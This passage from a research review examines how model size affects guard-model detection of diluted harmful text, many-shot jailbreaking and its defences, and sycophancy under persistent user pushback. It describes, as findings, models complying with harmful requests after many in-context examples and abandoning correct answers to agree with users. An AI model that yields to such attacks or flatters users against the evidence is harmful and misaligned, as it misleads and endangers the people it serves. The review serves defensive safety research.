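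The main test placed a harmful passage among harmless text from Wikipedia and increased the total length from 256 words to 32,768. On average, the share of harmful passages that the guards caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. A control test filled the whole length with copies of the harmful passage, so the text grew longer without becoming any less harmful. The share caught fell less, from 85.4% to 67.5%.

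The guards lost 51 points when length and dilution increased together and 18 points when only length increased, so dilution seems to account for roughly two-thirds of the loss. Its true share could be lower, because repeating a passage a hundred times also gives a guard a hundred chances to detect it, which may hide some of the harm from length.

Measurements inside six of the guards support the explanation. As harmless text accumulated, the guards' attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five, but it did not fall in the control test. Chen and colleagues then hid everything except the harmful passage from the guards, and the detection rate at the three longest lengths rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept the same amount of harmless text instead, the rate fell to 24.0%, so shortening the text was not enough by itself.

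A simple remedy is therefore to cut a long text into pieces and check each one separately. With 256-word pieces, the six guards' average score at the longest length rose from 40.2 to 78.1 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. This method takes more computation, and a guard that checks one piece at a time may miss harm that is only apparent from several pieces together.

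The study gives little evidence about the effect of size, because its guards, which range from 4B to 20B parameters, come from different developers and base models. The 20B guard's detection rate fell the least, from 83.7% to 68.9%. But two 7B guards had very different drops. PolyGuard's rate fell from 91.9% to 50.3%, and WildGuard's fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, partly because 40% of WildGuard's outputs at the longest length were unreadable. Since these two guards are the same size, such a large difference must come from something else, such as their training.

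### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model that makes the same mistake every time is a different kind of risk from one that makes a new mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by asking models the same question at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the individual answers differ from that average. If the right answer is C and a model always chooses B, its error is all bias. If it chooses a different option each time, some of the error is variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

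Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 thinking models up to 32B on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. They grouped the questions by how long the 32B model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easy questions, the remaining mistakes became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, although Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy.

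Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.16 is variance, and a large one has an error of 0.20, of which 0.10 is variance. The large model's answers vary less, but error-incoherence rises from 40% to 50% because bias falls faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern in a simpler experiment, in which they trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models made smaller errors, but a larger share of those errors was random.

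Reasoning length had a more regular effect than model size. Across all the tasks and frontier models in the study, mistakes were less consistent when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at any given reasoning length, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

Harder questions lead to longer attempts, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To rule that out, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly less consistent, though their accuracy was almost the same. Averaging several attempts reduces the variance, but it cannot undo actions an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

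The reasoning a model writes also becomes part of its context. Long reasoning might make mistakes less consistent because small random differences accumulate over many steps. Or the model might already be unsure, which could make it both reason for longer and vary its answers more. Comparing attempts at the same question can't separate these explanations, because an early error could lengthen one attempt and not another. A better test would be to insert reasoning of a fixed length with a chosen number of errors, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals.

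## Can enough examples in the context outweigh safety training, and does size matter?

A model that continues the patterns in its context may also continue a pattern of harmful replies. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this by filling the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Safety training makes the model more likely to refuse, so the outcome depends on how likely it is to refuse without the examples and how quickly that likelihood falls as examples are added, and model size could affect either.

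Tests of many-shot jailbreaking use up to several hundred examples, while the flipped-label experiments used a few dozen at most, so the jailbreaking tests are much better evidence about the effect of the amount of context. Each extra example adds length as well as harmful content, but length alone is unlikely to explain the results, since padding raised refusals in some models and lowered them in others.

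### The power law in the number of examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured the NLL of harmful replies, so a high value is good here. They fitted the formula

NLL = C × n^(−α) + K

where n is the number of examples. C and α set the intercept and slope, as in any power law, and K is a floor that the NLL approaches however many examples there are.

Many-shot jailbreaking failed completely on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all answer as if they had the trait. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) also followed power laws in the number of examples on harmless tasks, which suggests that many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context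 learning. If so, developers may struggle to remove the weakness without making models worse at learning from harmless examples.

Anil and colleagues compared five models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, labelled "tiny" to "huge" because Anthropic does not publish their parameter counts. On many tasks the larger models had a larger α, and they tended to need fewer examples to reach a given success rate. This supports the view that larger models follow their context more closely.

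An appendix to the same paper gives a different picture. It covers four models from an older family, with up to 52 billion parameters, and fits one formula to all of them:

NLL = A × (1 + n/n₀)^(−a) + B × (1 + N/N₀)^(−b)

N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The exponent a is the same for every model, so size changes the floor but not the slope. The formula fitted the results well on TruthfulQA, a standard test whose questions invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, but it did not fit the results on the psychopathy test.

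The difference matters because, under the joint formula, the safer of two models can't become the less safe one as examples accumulate. The formula puts size and number of examples in separate terms, so the gap in NLL between two models is the same after one example as after a thousand. If α grows with size, the gap changes with the number of examples, and the models' order can reverse. The joint formula fails on the psychopathy test, which is the only one of the three that concerns harmful behaviour and so the most relevant to safety testing. That failure doesn't prove that α depends on size, because the formula could be wrong in some other way.

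The two findings may also conflict less than they seem, because a lower floor can look like a steeper slope. Suppose two models both have C = 10 and α = 0.5, but the floor, K, is 5 for the small model and 1 for the large one. Between 1 and 100 examples, the small model's NLL falls from 15 to 6 and the large model's from 11 to 2. Straight lines through those points on logarithmic axes have slopes of 0.20 and 0.37, although the true exponent is 0.5 for both. The formula for the Claude 2.0 models includes K, which should guard against this mistake, but telling a low floor from a steep slope requires data from long contexts.

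### Where two curves cross

If K is zero for both models, the point where their curves cross is easy to find. Their NLLs are equal when

C_small × n^(−α_small) = C_large × n^(−α_large)

Collecting the powers of n on one side gives

n^(α_large − α_small) = C_large / C_small

so the curves cross at

n* = (C_large / C_small)^(1 / (α_large − α_small))

As a hypothetical example, suppose the small model has C = 10 and α = 0.2, and the large model has C = 20 and α = 0.5. Then n* = 2^(1/0.3), or about 10.

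| Harmful examples | NLL, small model | NLL, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The large model is much safer than the small model after one example, but no safer after ten. After a hundred, it gives the harmful reply a probability of about 14%, compared with 2% for the small model. This change in the models' order is pattern (b).

For the curves to cross, the large model must start out safer as well as have a steeper slope. If its C were 8 instead of 20, n* would be about 0.5, less than one example, so the large model would be less safe at every length. Anil and colleagues found that larger models tend to need fewer examples, which could be true with or without a crossing.

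Small errors in measuring the slopes also cause large errors in the crossing point n*, which limits the use of such fits for forecasting. With C twice as high in the large model, a difference in α of 0.3 puts the crossing at 10 examples, 0.2 at 32, and 0.1 at 1,024. A floor can remove the crossing altogether. If the large model in the table had K = 4, its NLL would stay above the small model's for any number of examples.

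### What safety training does to the curve

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while they trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. The models became less likely to give a harmful reply after only a few examples, but adding more examples still made harmful replies more likely, as it had before the training.

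The researchers then trained models on the attack itself, using contexts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a good reply, and tested them on up to 30 examples. Again the intercept rose, while the slope and K stayed about the same, whether they used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

How much a higher intercept helps depends on the slope. With K = 0, the NLL falls to some danger level T when

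n = (C / T)^(1/α)

Doubling C therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α), which is 32 if α is 0.2 and 4 if α is 0.5. If larger models do have steeper slopes, training that raises C by the same proportion in every model protects the larger ones less. This follows from the formula, but none of these studies measured it directly. A developer could compensate by giving the larger model more safety training.

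### Examples as evidence

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why safety training might not change the slope. It treats the model as if it were inferring, from evidence in the context, which behaviour is called for.

Suppose there are two possible behaviours, complying with harmful requests and refusing them. Let O₀ be the odds of complying before the model reads any examples. By Bayes' theorem, each example multiplies those odds by the ratio

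r = P(example, if the behaviour is complying) / P(example, if the behaviour is refusing)

After n examples, the odds are

Oₙ = O₀ × rⁿ

and taking logarithms gives

ln Oₙ = ln O₀ + n × ln r

The two behaviours become equally likely when n = −ln O₀ / ln r. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the logarithm of the prior odds, so even a large cut in the prior adds relatively few examples. If the prior probability of complying is one in a thousand and each example triples the odds, the odds are even after 6.3 examples. If safety training makes complying a thousand times less likely, cutting the prior to one in a million, the number needed only doubles to 12.6.

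This account also explains why short tests can be misleading. With a prior of one in a million, the probability of complying is only 6% after ten examples but 98% after sixteen.

The full law also averages the probability of the next harmful reply under the two behaviours, weighted by how likely each behaviour now is. It includes an efficiency factor that lets one example count as more or less than one full update, since real examples differ in length and in how informative they are. Training that changes only the prior delays the rise in harmful replies by a fixed number of examples, while training that changes the efficiency or r changes the pace of the rise. These effects roughly correspond to changes in the intercept and the slope, respectively.

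The doubling depends on every example counting equally. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that later examples count for less. Their version is

ln Oₙ = ln O₀ + γ × n^(1−δ)

where γ is the strength of the evidence and δ sets how quickly its value declines. The behaviours are now equally likely at

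n* = (−ln O₀ / γ)^(1/(1−δ))

If δ is 0.5, doubling the logarithm of the prior odds multiplies n* by four instead of two. With γ equal to ln 3, cutting the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the number of examples needed from about 40 to about 160. Lowering the prior is therefore a better defence than the simple calculation suggests, although a long enough context still overcomes it.

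Bigelow and colleagues tested this formula on models of 7B to 9B parameters, with up to 128 examples of answers from someone with an undesirable personality or outlook. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B, which began to match the personality after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. This agrees with the Claude 2.0 results, but it compares only two sizes within the Llama family, and the researchers ran the models in compressed form.

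### Does fine-tuning move the prior less in larger models?

To see what fine-tuning changes, Arora and colleagues trained seven small models from scratch, from 8 million to 114 million parameters. The training text came in equal shares from five artificial text generators, so the correct prior for each was one in five. All the models received about the same amount of computation. The two smallest could not learn the task from examples, so the findings about size come from the five models with at least 22 million parameters.

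They then fine-tuned each model on text from one of the generators, as a simplified version of training a model to favour one behaviour. The prior shifted abruptly towards the favoured generator after enough fine-tuning, and larger models needed more. What the models had learned about each generator changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size. In these models, the same amount of fine-tuning therefore suppresses an unwanted behaviour less in a larger model.

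The experiment also shows how easily a difference in training can be mistaken for an effect of size. When Arora and colleagues trained all the models for the same number of steps, fine-tuning seemed to change the larger models' knowledge much less than the smaller models'. Most of this difference disappeared when the models received equal computation, because the small models trained for the same number of steps had not finished learning. Equal computation did not remove the slower change in the prior.

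Fine-tuning does not always leave a model's knowledge intact. The researchers also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. This changed the probabilities that the models gave to text from all five generators, and lowered them even for the favoured generator. Whether safety training changes only the prior may therefore depend on the training method. The largest of these models is also thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, so the trend with size may not hold at that scale.

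### Real models from 1B to 405B

Arora and colleagues next fitted the Bayesian law and three other formulas, including the power law, to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models from 1B to 405B parameters. The tests covered reasoning, general knowledge, three bad personality traits and compliance with harmful requests. Most differences in how well the formulas fit were not statistically significant. The data are compatible with the Bayesian account but do not single it out, and the researchers do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

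The law fit much worse for harmful requests than for personality traits, although the paper describes it as accurate on both ability and safety tests. The typical error was 1% to 11% of the average probability on the personality questions and 19% to 121% on harmful requests, where the other formulas did about as badly. This may be partly because some of the probabilities for harmful requests were close to zero, which inflates relative error. Either way, the good fits on yes/no personality questions are weak evidence that the law describes compliance with dangerous requests.

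A comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B keeps size fixed. Instruction tuning lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the model still became almost certain that the context called for it. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning merely changes the prior. The fitted efficiencies complicate that conclusion:

| Test | Efficiency, base model | Efficiency, tuned model |
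|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 |

If tuning had changed only the prior, the two columns would be about equal. To make the same number of updates, the tuned model needed 2.4 to 4.2 times as many examples on the personality tests, but fewer than half as many on harmful requests.

In the law, the speed of learning depends on both efficiency and how strongly each update favours the harmful behaviour, which may also have changed. The law gives an estimate of the probability of the harmful reply once the model is certain which behaviour the context calls for. For harmful requests, this ceiling fell from 85% in the base model to 39% in the tuned one. A lower ceiling on the probability means a higher floor on the NLL, and Anil and colleagues say an effective defence could raise this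 floor or reduce the slope. These fitted constants come from one model with a context of 8,000 tokens and may be imprecise, but they do not support the idea that only the prior changed.

### Defences that flatten the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, report that training can change the slope after all. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks followed by a proper reply and ordinary harmless chats. They measured the slope of the NLL against the number of examples on logarithmic axes, where a negative slope means that more examples make harmful replies more likely.

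In a test where the examples showed an assistant insulting the user, fine-tuning changed the slope from −0.013 to +0.001, so additional examples no longer had any real effect. After fine-tuning, the slope was also slightly positive on two of three sets of harmful requests, but it was still negative on the third, at −0.011.

The change was just as clear in the models' replies. After 48 examples of insults, the original model replied appropriately 3% to 4% of the time and the fine-tuned model 97% to 100%. The ranges come from using two language models as judges. On the set of harmful requests where the slope stayed negative, appropriate replies rose from about 55% to 98%. The fine-tuned model learned a harmless task from examples just as well and refused fewer harmless requests. In ordinary long conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often.

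Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier results to the variety of attacks in their training data. They say that a model fine-tuned without that variety did not resist attacks unlike those in its training. How far the tests went beyond the training lengths may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so they measured resistance well beyond the lengths used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 examples of harmful requests, or 65 of insults, and tested on up to 48. A flat slope within the training range doesn't show that the slope stays flat at 500 examples.

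For the set with the negative slope, they estimate that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the longest context they could test but a small fraction of a current model's window. They suggest that training on longer attacks might solve the problem if it arose.

The study covers a single model size, but it suggests one way size could matter. Ackerman and Panickssery tested both fine-tuning and a filter that removes some of the formatting in an attack. The filter alone protected the untuned 8B model well on harmful requests. They suspect this is partly because a model this small cannot recognise the pattern without the formatting. A larger model might, in which case the filter would help less and fine-tuning would matter more. If they are right, a small model can pass this kind of test because it is less capable rather than better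 trained.

Activation steering, by contrast, adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering shifts the log odds of a behaviour by a constant, whatever the number of examples. It therefore acts like a change in the prior. Steering away from a harmful behaviour means that more examples are needed before the behaviour takes over, but it doesn't change how evidence from the examples accumulates. Steering too hard made the yes/no answers no better than chance.

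### One refusal against many examples

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, leave the model unchanged and add one fixed example of a refusal to the context. They tested this defence with 32 to 256 harmful examples. These are the attack's success rates:

| Model | No defence | With one refusal added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Peaked at 63.5%, with 64 examples | Below 4.2% |
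| Qwen2.5 7B | Rose from 22.0% to 39.5% | Below 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rose to 10.7% | Below 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rose to 12.1% | Below 2.5% |

With the defence, the success rates stayed about the same as the number of harmful examples grew. However, the NLL of a harmful reply could fall from 20 to 10, making the reply about 22,000 times more likely, while the success rate stayed close to zero. The defence might therefore have flattened the slope, or raised the intercept so far that 256 examples were too few to overcome it. The undefended figures are also inconsistent. The paper's main results give 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen with 32 examples, while its experiment on length gives the same figures for 64 and 256 examples.

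Simple Bayesian counting does not easily explain the success of a single refusal. If each example multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio, one refusal should cancel only a few harmful examples, and its position should not matter. But with 32 harmful examples, a refusal at the start of the context lowered Llama's rate only from 63.5% to 58.0%, while one at the end lowered it to 4.2%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues prefer to explain many-shot jailbreaking as temporary fine-tuning, in which reading harmful examples changes the model's internal state much as training on them would. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they found that this state moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones as the number of examples increased from 1 to 16. They argue that a refusal has an unusually large effect because the model learned during safety training to give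 nearly the same response to many different harmful requests.

The paper's mathematics is less convincing than its measurements, because it does not explain why the attack gets stronger as the context grows. The formula for the shift averages the effects of the examples instead of adding them, so a hundred similar examples would move the model no further than one, unless the size of each step also grew with the number of examples.

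### Larger models and newer models

The two small open models in the table were the easiest to jailbreak, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3 was much harder. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose sizes are unpublished, were also hard to jailbreak, with attacks succeeding about 10% of the time after 32 examples. This looks like the opposite of what Anil and colleagues found in the Claude 2.0 family, but these models come from different developers and had different safety training.

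Both results could hold at once. A large model with thorough safety training could start out far more resistant to the attack and still lose resistance faster as examples accumulate. The attack also became more successful with more examples against DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so 256 examples may not be enough to show how successful it would be with the thousands that fit in current context windows.

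Studies of jailbreaks in general do not settle whether size matters either. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which larger models tended to be modestly more robust, though not reliably, and another in which models trained with more computation were less robust on jailbreak tests. The newest models in these many-shot experiments date from 2025, so there is no comparable evidence on the slope in the models people use now.

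Reasoning before answering may change the effect of adding examples more than model size does, as it did when a model's context contained its own wrong totals. Zaremba and colleagues tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on mathematics problems. The context contained examples that pushed the model towards a wrong answer, such as always replying "42". They varied the length of the attack and the amount of reasoning. More reasoning generally made the attack less successful, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The results were similar for both models.

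In some cases, a little reasoning initially made the attack more successful, perhaps because the model needed some computation to infer the task from the examples. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, so it may add to good safety training but not make up for poor training. Reasoning also helped less when the rules were unclear. Zaremba and colleagues found that some requests for harmful information succeeded however long the model reasoned, because the attacker had found wording that did not clearly break the rules.

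## Do larger models give in more or less to a persistent user?

A user can push a model towards a bad answer without any examples, just by disagreeing with it. A model is sycophantic if it agrees with the user against the evidence or against its own earlier correct answer. The results on size seem to contradict each other. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that larger models were more sycophantic, while a 2025 test with repeated disagreement found that larger models took longer to give in.

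### Single questions of opinion

Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists this result as early evidence that sycophancy can worsen with scale. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues extended the 2022 test to PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters.

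The questions came from surveys of language researchers and philosophers and from a political quiz. The user first revealed a view, for example by describing themselves as liberal, and then asked for the model's opinion. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from PaLM-8B to PaLM-62B, and by a further 10.0% to PaLM-540B. Without the user's view in the prompt, the models no longer leaned towards the answers that matched it, so the stated view caused the sycophancy.

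These questions have no correct answer, and the user spoke only once, before the model had given an answer. The test therefore measured how often a model repeats a user's view, not how easily it abandons its own. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. If so, the smaller models scored well partly because they were less capable. Similarly, small models kept their accuracy when labels were flipped because they could not follow the flipped labels.

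### Turns before a model gives way

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a test in which the user keeps pushing for five turns. It has three parts. In one, the model has to defend an assigned position in a debate. In the other two, it has to challenge a stereotype or a false premise hidden in the user's question.

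The test has two measures. Turn of Flip is the average number of turns the model holds the right position before it first fails, up to five. Number of Flip is how often it changes sides from one turn to the next. A model that holds for two turns, gives in, recovers and gives in again scores 2 on the first measure and 3 on the second.

| Instruction-tuned model | Debate: turns held | Debate: flips | Stereotypes: turns held | False premises: turns held |
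|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 2.63 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.65 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 1.94 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.85 | 0.08 | 1.39 | 1.90 |

The larger models took longer to give in in every part, but the difference was large only in the debates. In the part on stereotypes, even the 70B and 72B models lasted less than a turn and a half on average.

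A high score in these debates partly reflects the ability to follow instructions through a conversation, as well as resistance to sycophancy, because the model had instructions to defend its position and the user repeated the same sentence of disagreement each time. When Qwen2.5 7B started on the assigned side, it still held that side after one objection only 15% of the time. Together with its average of 0.83 turns, this implies that it failed to take the assigned side in more than a quarter of debates, before the user had disagreed.

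Lack of knowledge explains some of the failures on false premises. Hong and colleagues took cases where a model had missed that a premise was false and asked it directly whether the premise was true. Depending on the model, it correctly answered "false" in 51% to 75% of these cases. In the rest, it may have lacked the relevant knowledge, and larger models presumably have more of it.

Training mattered too. Against stereotypes, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B held for 1.77 turns and the instruction-tuned version for 1.32. The other Qwen and Llama pairs showed the same loss, but instruction tuning roughly doubled the score of Gemma 2 9B, from 1.17 to 2.36. In the debates, the loss was concentrated in small models. The share of replies that survived the first objection fell from 71% to 15% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 94% to 45% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 100% to 98% in Qwen2.5 14B. In the 72B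 model it rose from 89% to 100%. (Base models tended to repeat their previous output in debates, which looks like firmness but isn't.)

### One objection to a correct answer

*Sycophancy under Pressure* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested models on science questions with known answers. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers call this a multi-turn test, but the user objected only once. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

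| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B, 32B, 72B) | 98% | 15% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 93% | 68% | 51% |
| Llama (3.1 8B, 3.3 70B) | 92% | | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that size has no clear correlation with sycophancy. This holds for Qwen2.5, where the 72B model gave in four times as often as the 32B one. Knowledge can't explain that difference, since the two scored almost the same without pressure (95.3% and 95.1%). But the smallest model gave in most often in all three families, and the Gemma models gave in less with each increase in size. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, most of the open models gave up at least 94% of their correct answers, which left almost no room for a size trend.

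A change of answer can also be an improvement. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked eight models general-knowledge questions, then objected once with a phrase such as "That doesn't sound right to me." They calculated the ratio of correct answers that became wrong to wrong answers that became correct. It fell from 5.0 in Qwen2.5 0.5B to 0.7 in the 14B version, and from 3.6 in Llama 3.2 1B to 1.0 in Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen2.5 14B result contradicts the prediction they made before collecting the data, that objections would spoil more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones at every size.

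The falling ratio shows that larger models make better use of an objection. The ratio alone does not show that they are firmer, because more repairs would lower it even without fewer losses. The measurements are also fragile. Running the models at lower numerical precision changed about one outcome in ten, and simple and emotional objections ranked in opposite orders in the Qwen and Llama families.

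### Up to 25 turns

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scripted user with a language model that plays a stubborn, mistaken person. This simulated user reads each reply and picks a new argument from a menu of 24 tactics, for up to 25 turns. A conversation counts as a collapse once the tested model asserts the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. The test covers 100 false premises and 100 stereotypes.

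| Model | False premises: wrong from the start | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 37% | 57% | 90% | 17% | 44% |

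Tang and colleagues' collapse rates include cases where the model never gave the right answer and so couldn't abandon it. They count these cases as collapses at turn 1 but flag them in a separate column. Excluding them barely changes the commercial models' results. Claude Sonnet 5's rate by turn 25, for instance, drops from 74% to 73%. But Olmo's rate by turn 5 drops from 57% to 32%.

The researchers stress that collapse rises with the number of turns in every model. Their measure can only rise, because a conversation ends at its first collapse and stays in the count. The size and timing of the rise are more informative. Of the false-premise conversations in which Claude Sonnet 5 had not collapsed by the end of turn 5, 34% collapsed in the next five turns. Of those in which it had not collapsed by the end of turn 20, only 7% collapsed in the last five turns. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures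 were 27% and 17%. A five-turn test therefore misses many failures, but the risk per turn does not keep growing.

Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses examined, so the collapses were mostly not failures of knowledge.

### Opinion against fact

The first way to reconcile the early results with the later ones is that greater size makes a model less likely to give in on matters of fact but not on matters of opinion. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's lead, which is how far it favours its own answer before the user speaks, from the user's push, which is how far the user's suggestion moves the model towards another answer. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

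Suppose a small model prefers the right answer by 20 percentage points and a large one by 60, and the user's suggestion reduces both margins by 30 points. The small model switches and the large one doesn't, although both are equally susceptible. On a question of opinion, extra knowledge doesn't widen the large model's margin, so larger models could give in less than small ones on facts but just as much on opinions. The same explanation would apply to the larger models that resisted false statements in one-sentence contexts.

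Three results don't fit this well. Wei and colleagues also tested absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All the Flan-PaLM models except the smallest rejected these almost every time when the user gave no opinion, but models of every size tended to agree once the user said they agreed with the sum, even where the model had a large lead on a plain fact. In SYCON-Bench's debates on matters of opinion, larger models held out much longer, though the instruction to defend a side may have given them a lead. And the models in *SPINE* resisted stereotypes, which the researchers class as subjective, better than false facts. Tang and colleagues attribute this to training that penalises endorsing stereotypes, and to the lack of equivalent training for holding on to a correct fact.

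### How preference training could amplify agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain mathematically how training can make a model more agreeable. In preference training, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model that predicts those choices, then train the language model towards replies with high rewards while keeping it close to its starting point. Ideally, the result is

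P_new(reply) ∝ P_old(reply) × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to give agreement a higher reward, and training makes it more common.

In the simplest case, every agreeing reply gets the same reward, which is Δ higher than the reward for correcting the user. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βΔ).

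| Chance of agreeing with a false claim before training | After weak training (βΔ = 1) | After strong training (βΔ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% |

Weak training changes an already confident model much less. Shapira and colleagues say that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but strong training still raises the 1% to 17%. The theory has no term for model size, but it does suggest why size might help on facts. A larger model is more likely to start near 1% on a fact it knows, whereas no model is that certain on a question of opinion.

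But preference training cannot be the whole cause, because PaLM and Flan-PaLM became more sycophantic with size without it. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories, and in most of those histories the models already gave in to users before post-training began. Preference training can still add to the problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy grew roughly as a power law in the number of preference examples, and that it took at least 75,000 examples to match the sycophancy of a fully trained model. Discarding over 70% of the dataset would make no difference, so filtering out a few bad examples is unlikely to help.

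### One turn against many

Persistence usually makes a model give in more often. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models of 7B to 9B parameters, and all three gave in more often when the user stated a wrong opinion over several rounds instead of one. But in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five models that process images as well as text, Grok 4.2's rate of sycophantic reasoning fell from 37% with single-turn pressure to 11% with multi-turn pressure.

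The early studies likely found the opposite trend with size because their models had no answer or assigned position to defend when the user's opinion appeared, whereas models in the later tests had one or the other. The number of turns doesn't explain the difference, because small models did worst both after a single objection on ARC-Challenge and over the five turns of SYCON-Bench.

Multi-turn tests also need a control, because models can change their answers over several turns without any pressure. Huang and Cai included a neutral message in which the user said only that they had looked at the question again. After its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B abandoned its planted answer 46% of the time in response to that message. Without the control, all of those changes would have counted as sycophancy.

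Tests with the same number of turns can also differ greatly in difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 20% of conversations with the fixed scripts from SYCON-Bench, and in 50% with the adaptive user from *SPINE*, on the same false premises. When Tang and colleagues limited the adaptive user to four tactics, the rate was 33%.

### Training recipe against size

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) give the clearest comparison of model size with training generation. They measured how strongly a model separates true premises from false ones when it chooses between "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply. A higher number means more resistance to a false premise.

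| Model | Training generation | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 3.5 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 3.5 | 6.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3 | 13.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.5 | 13.72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5 | 19.34 |

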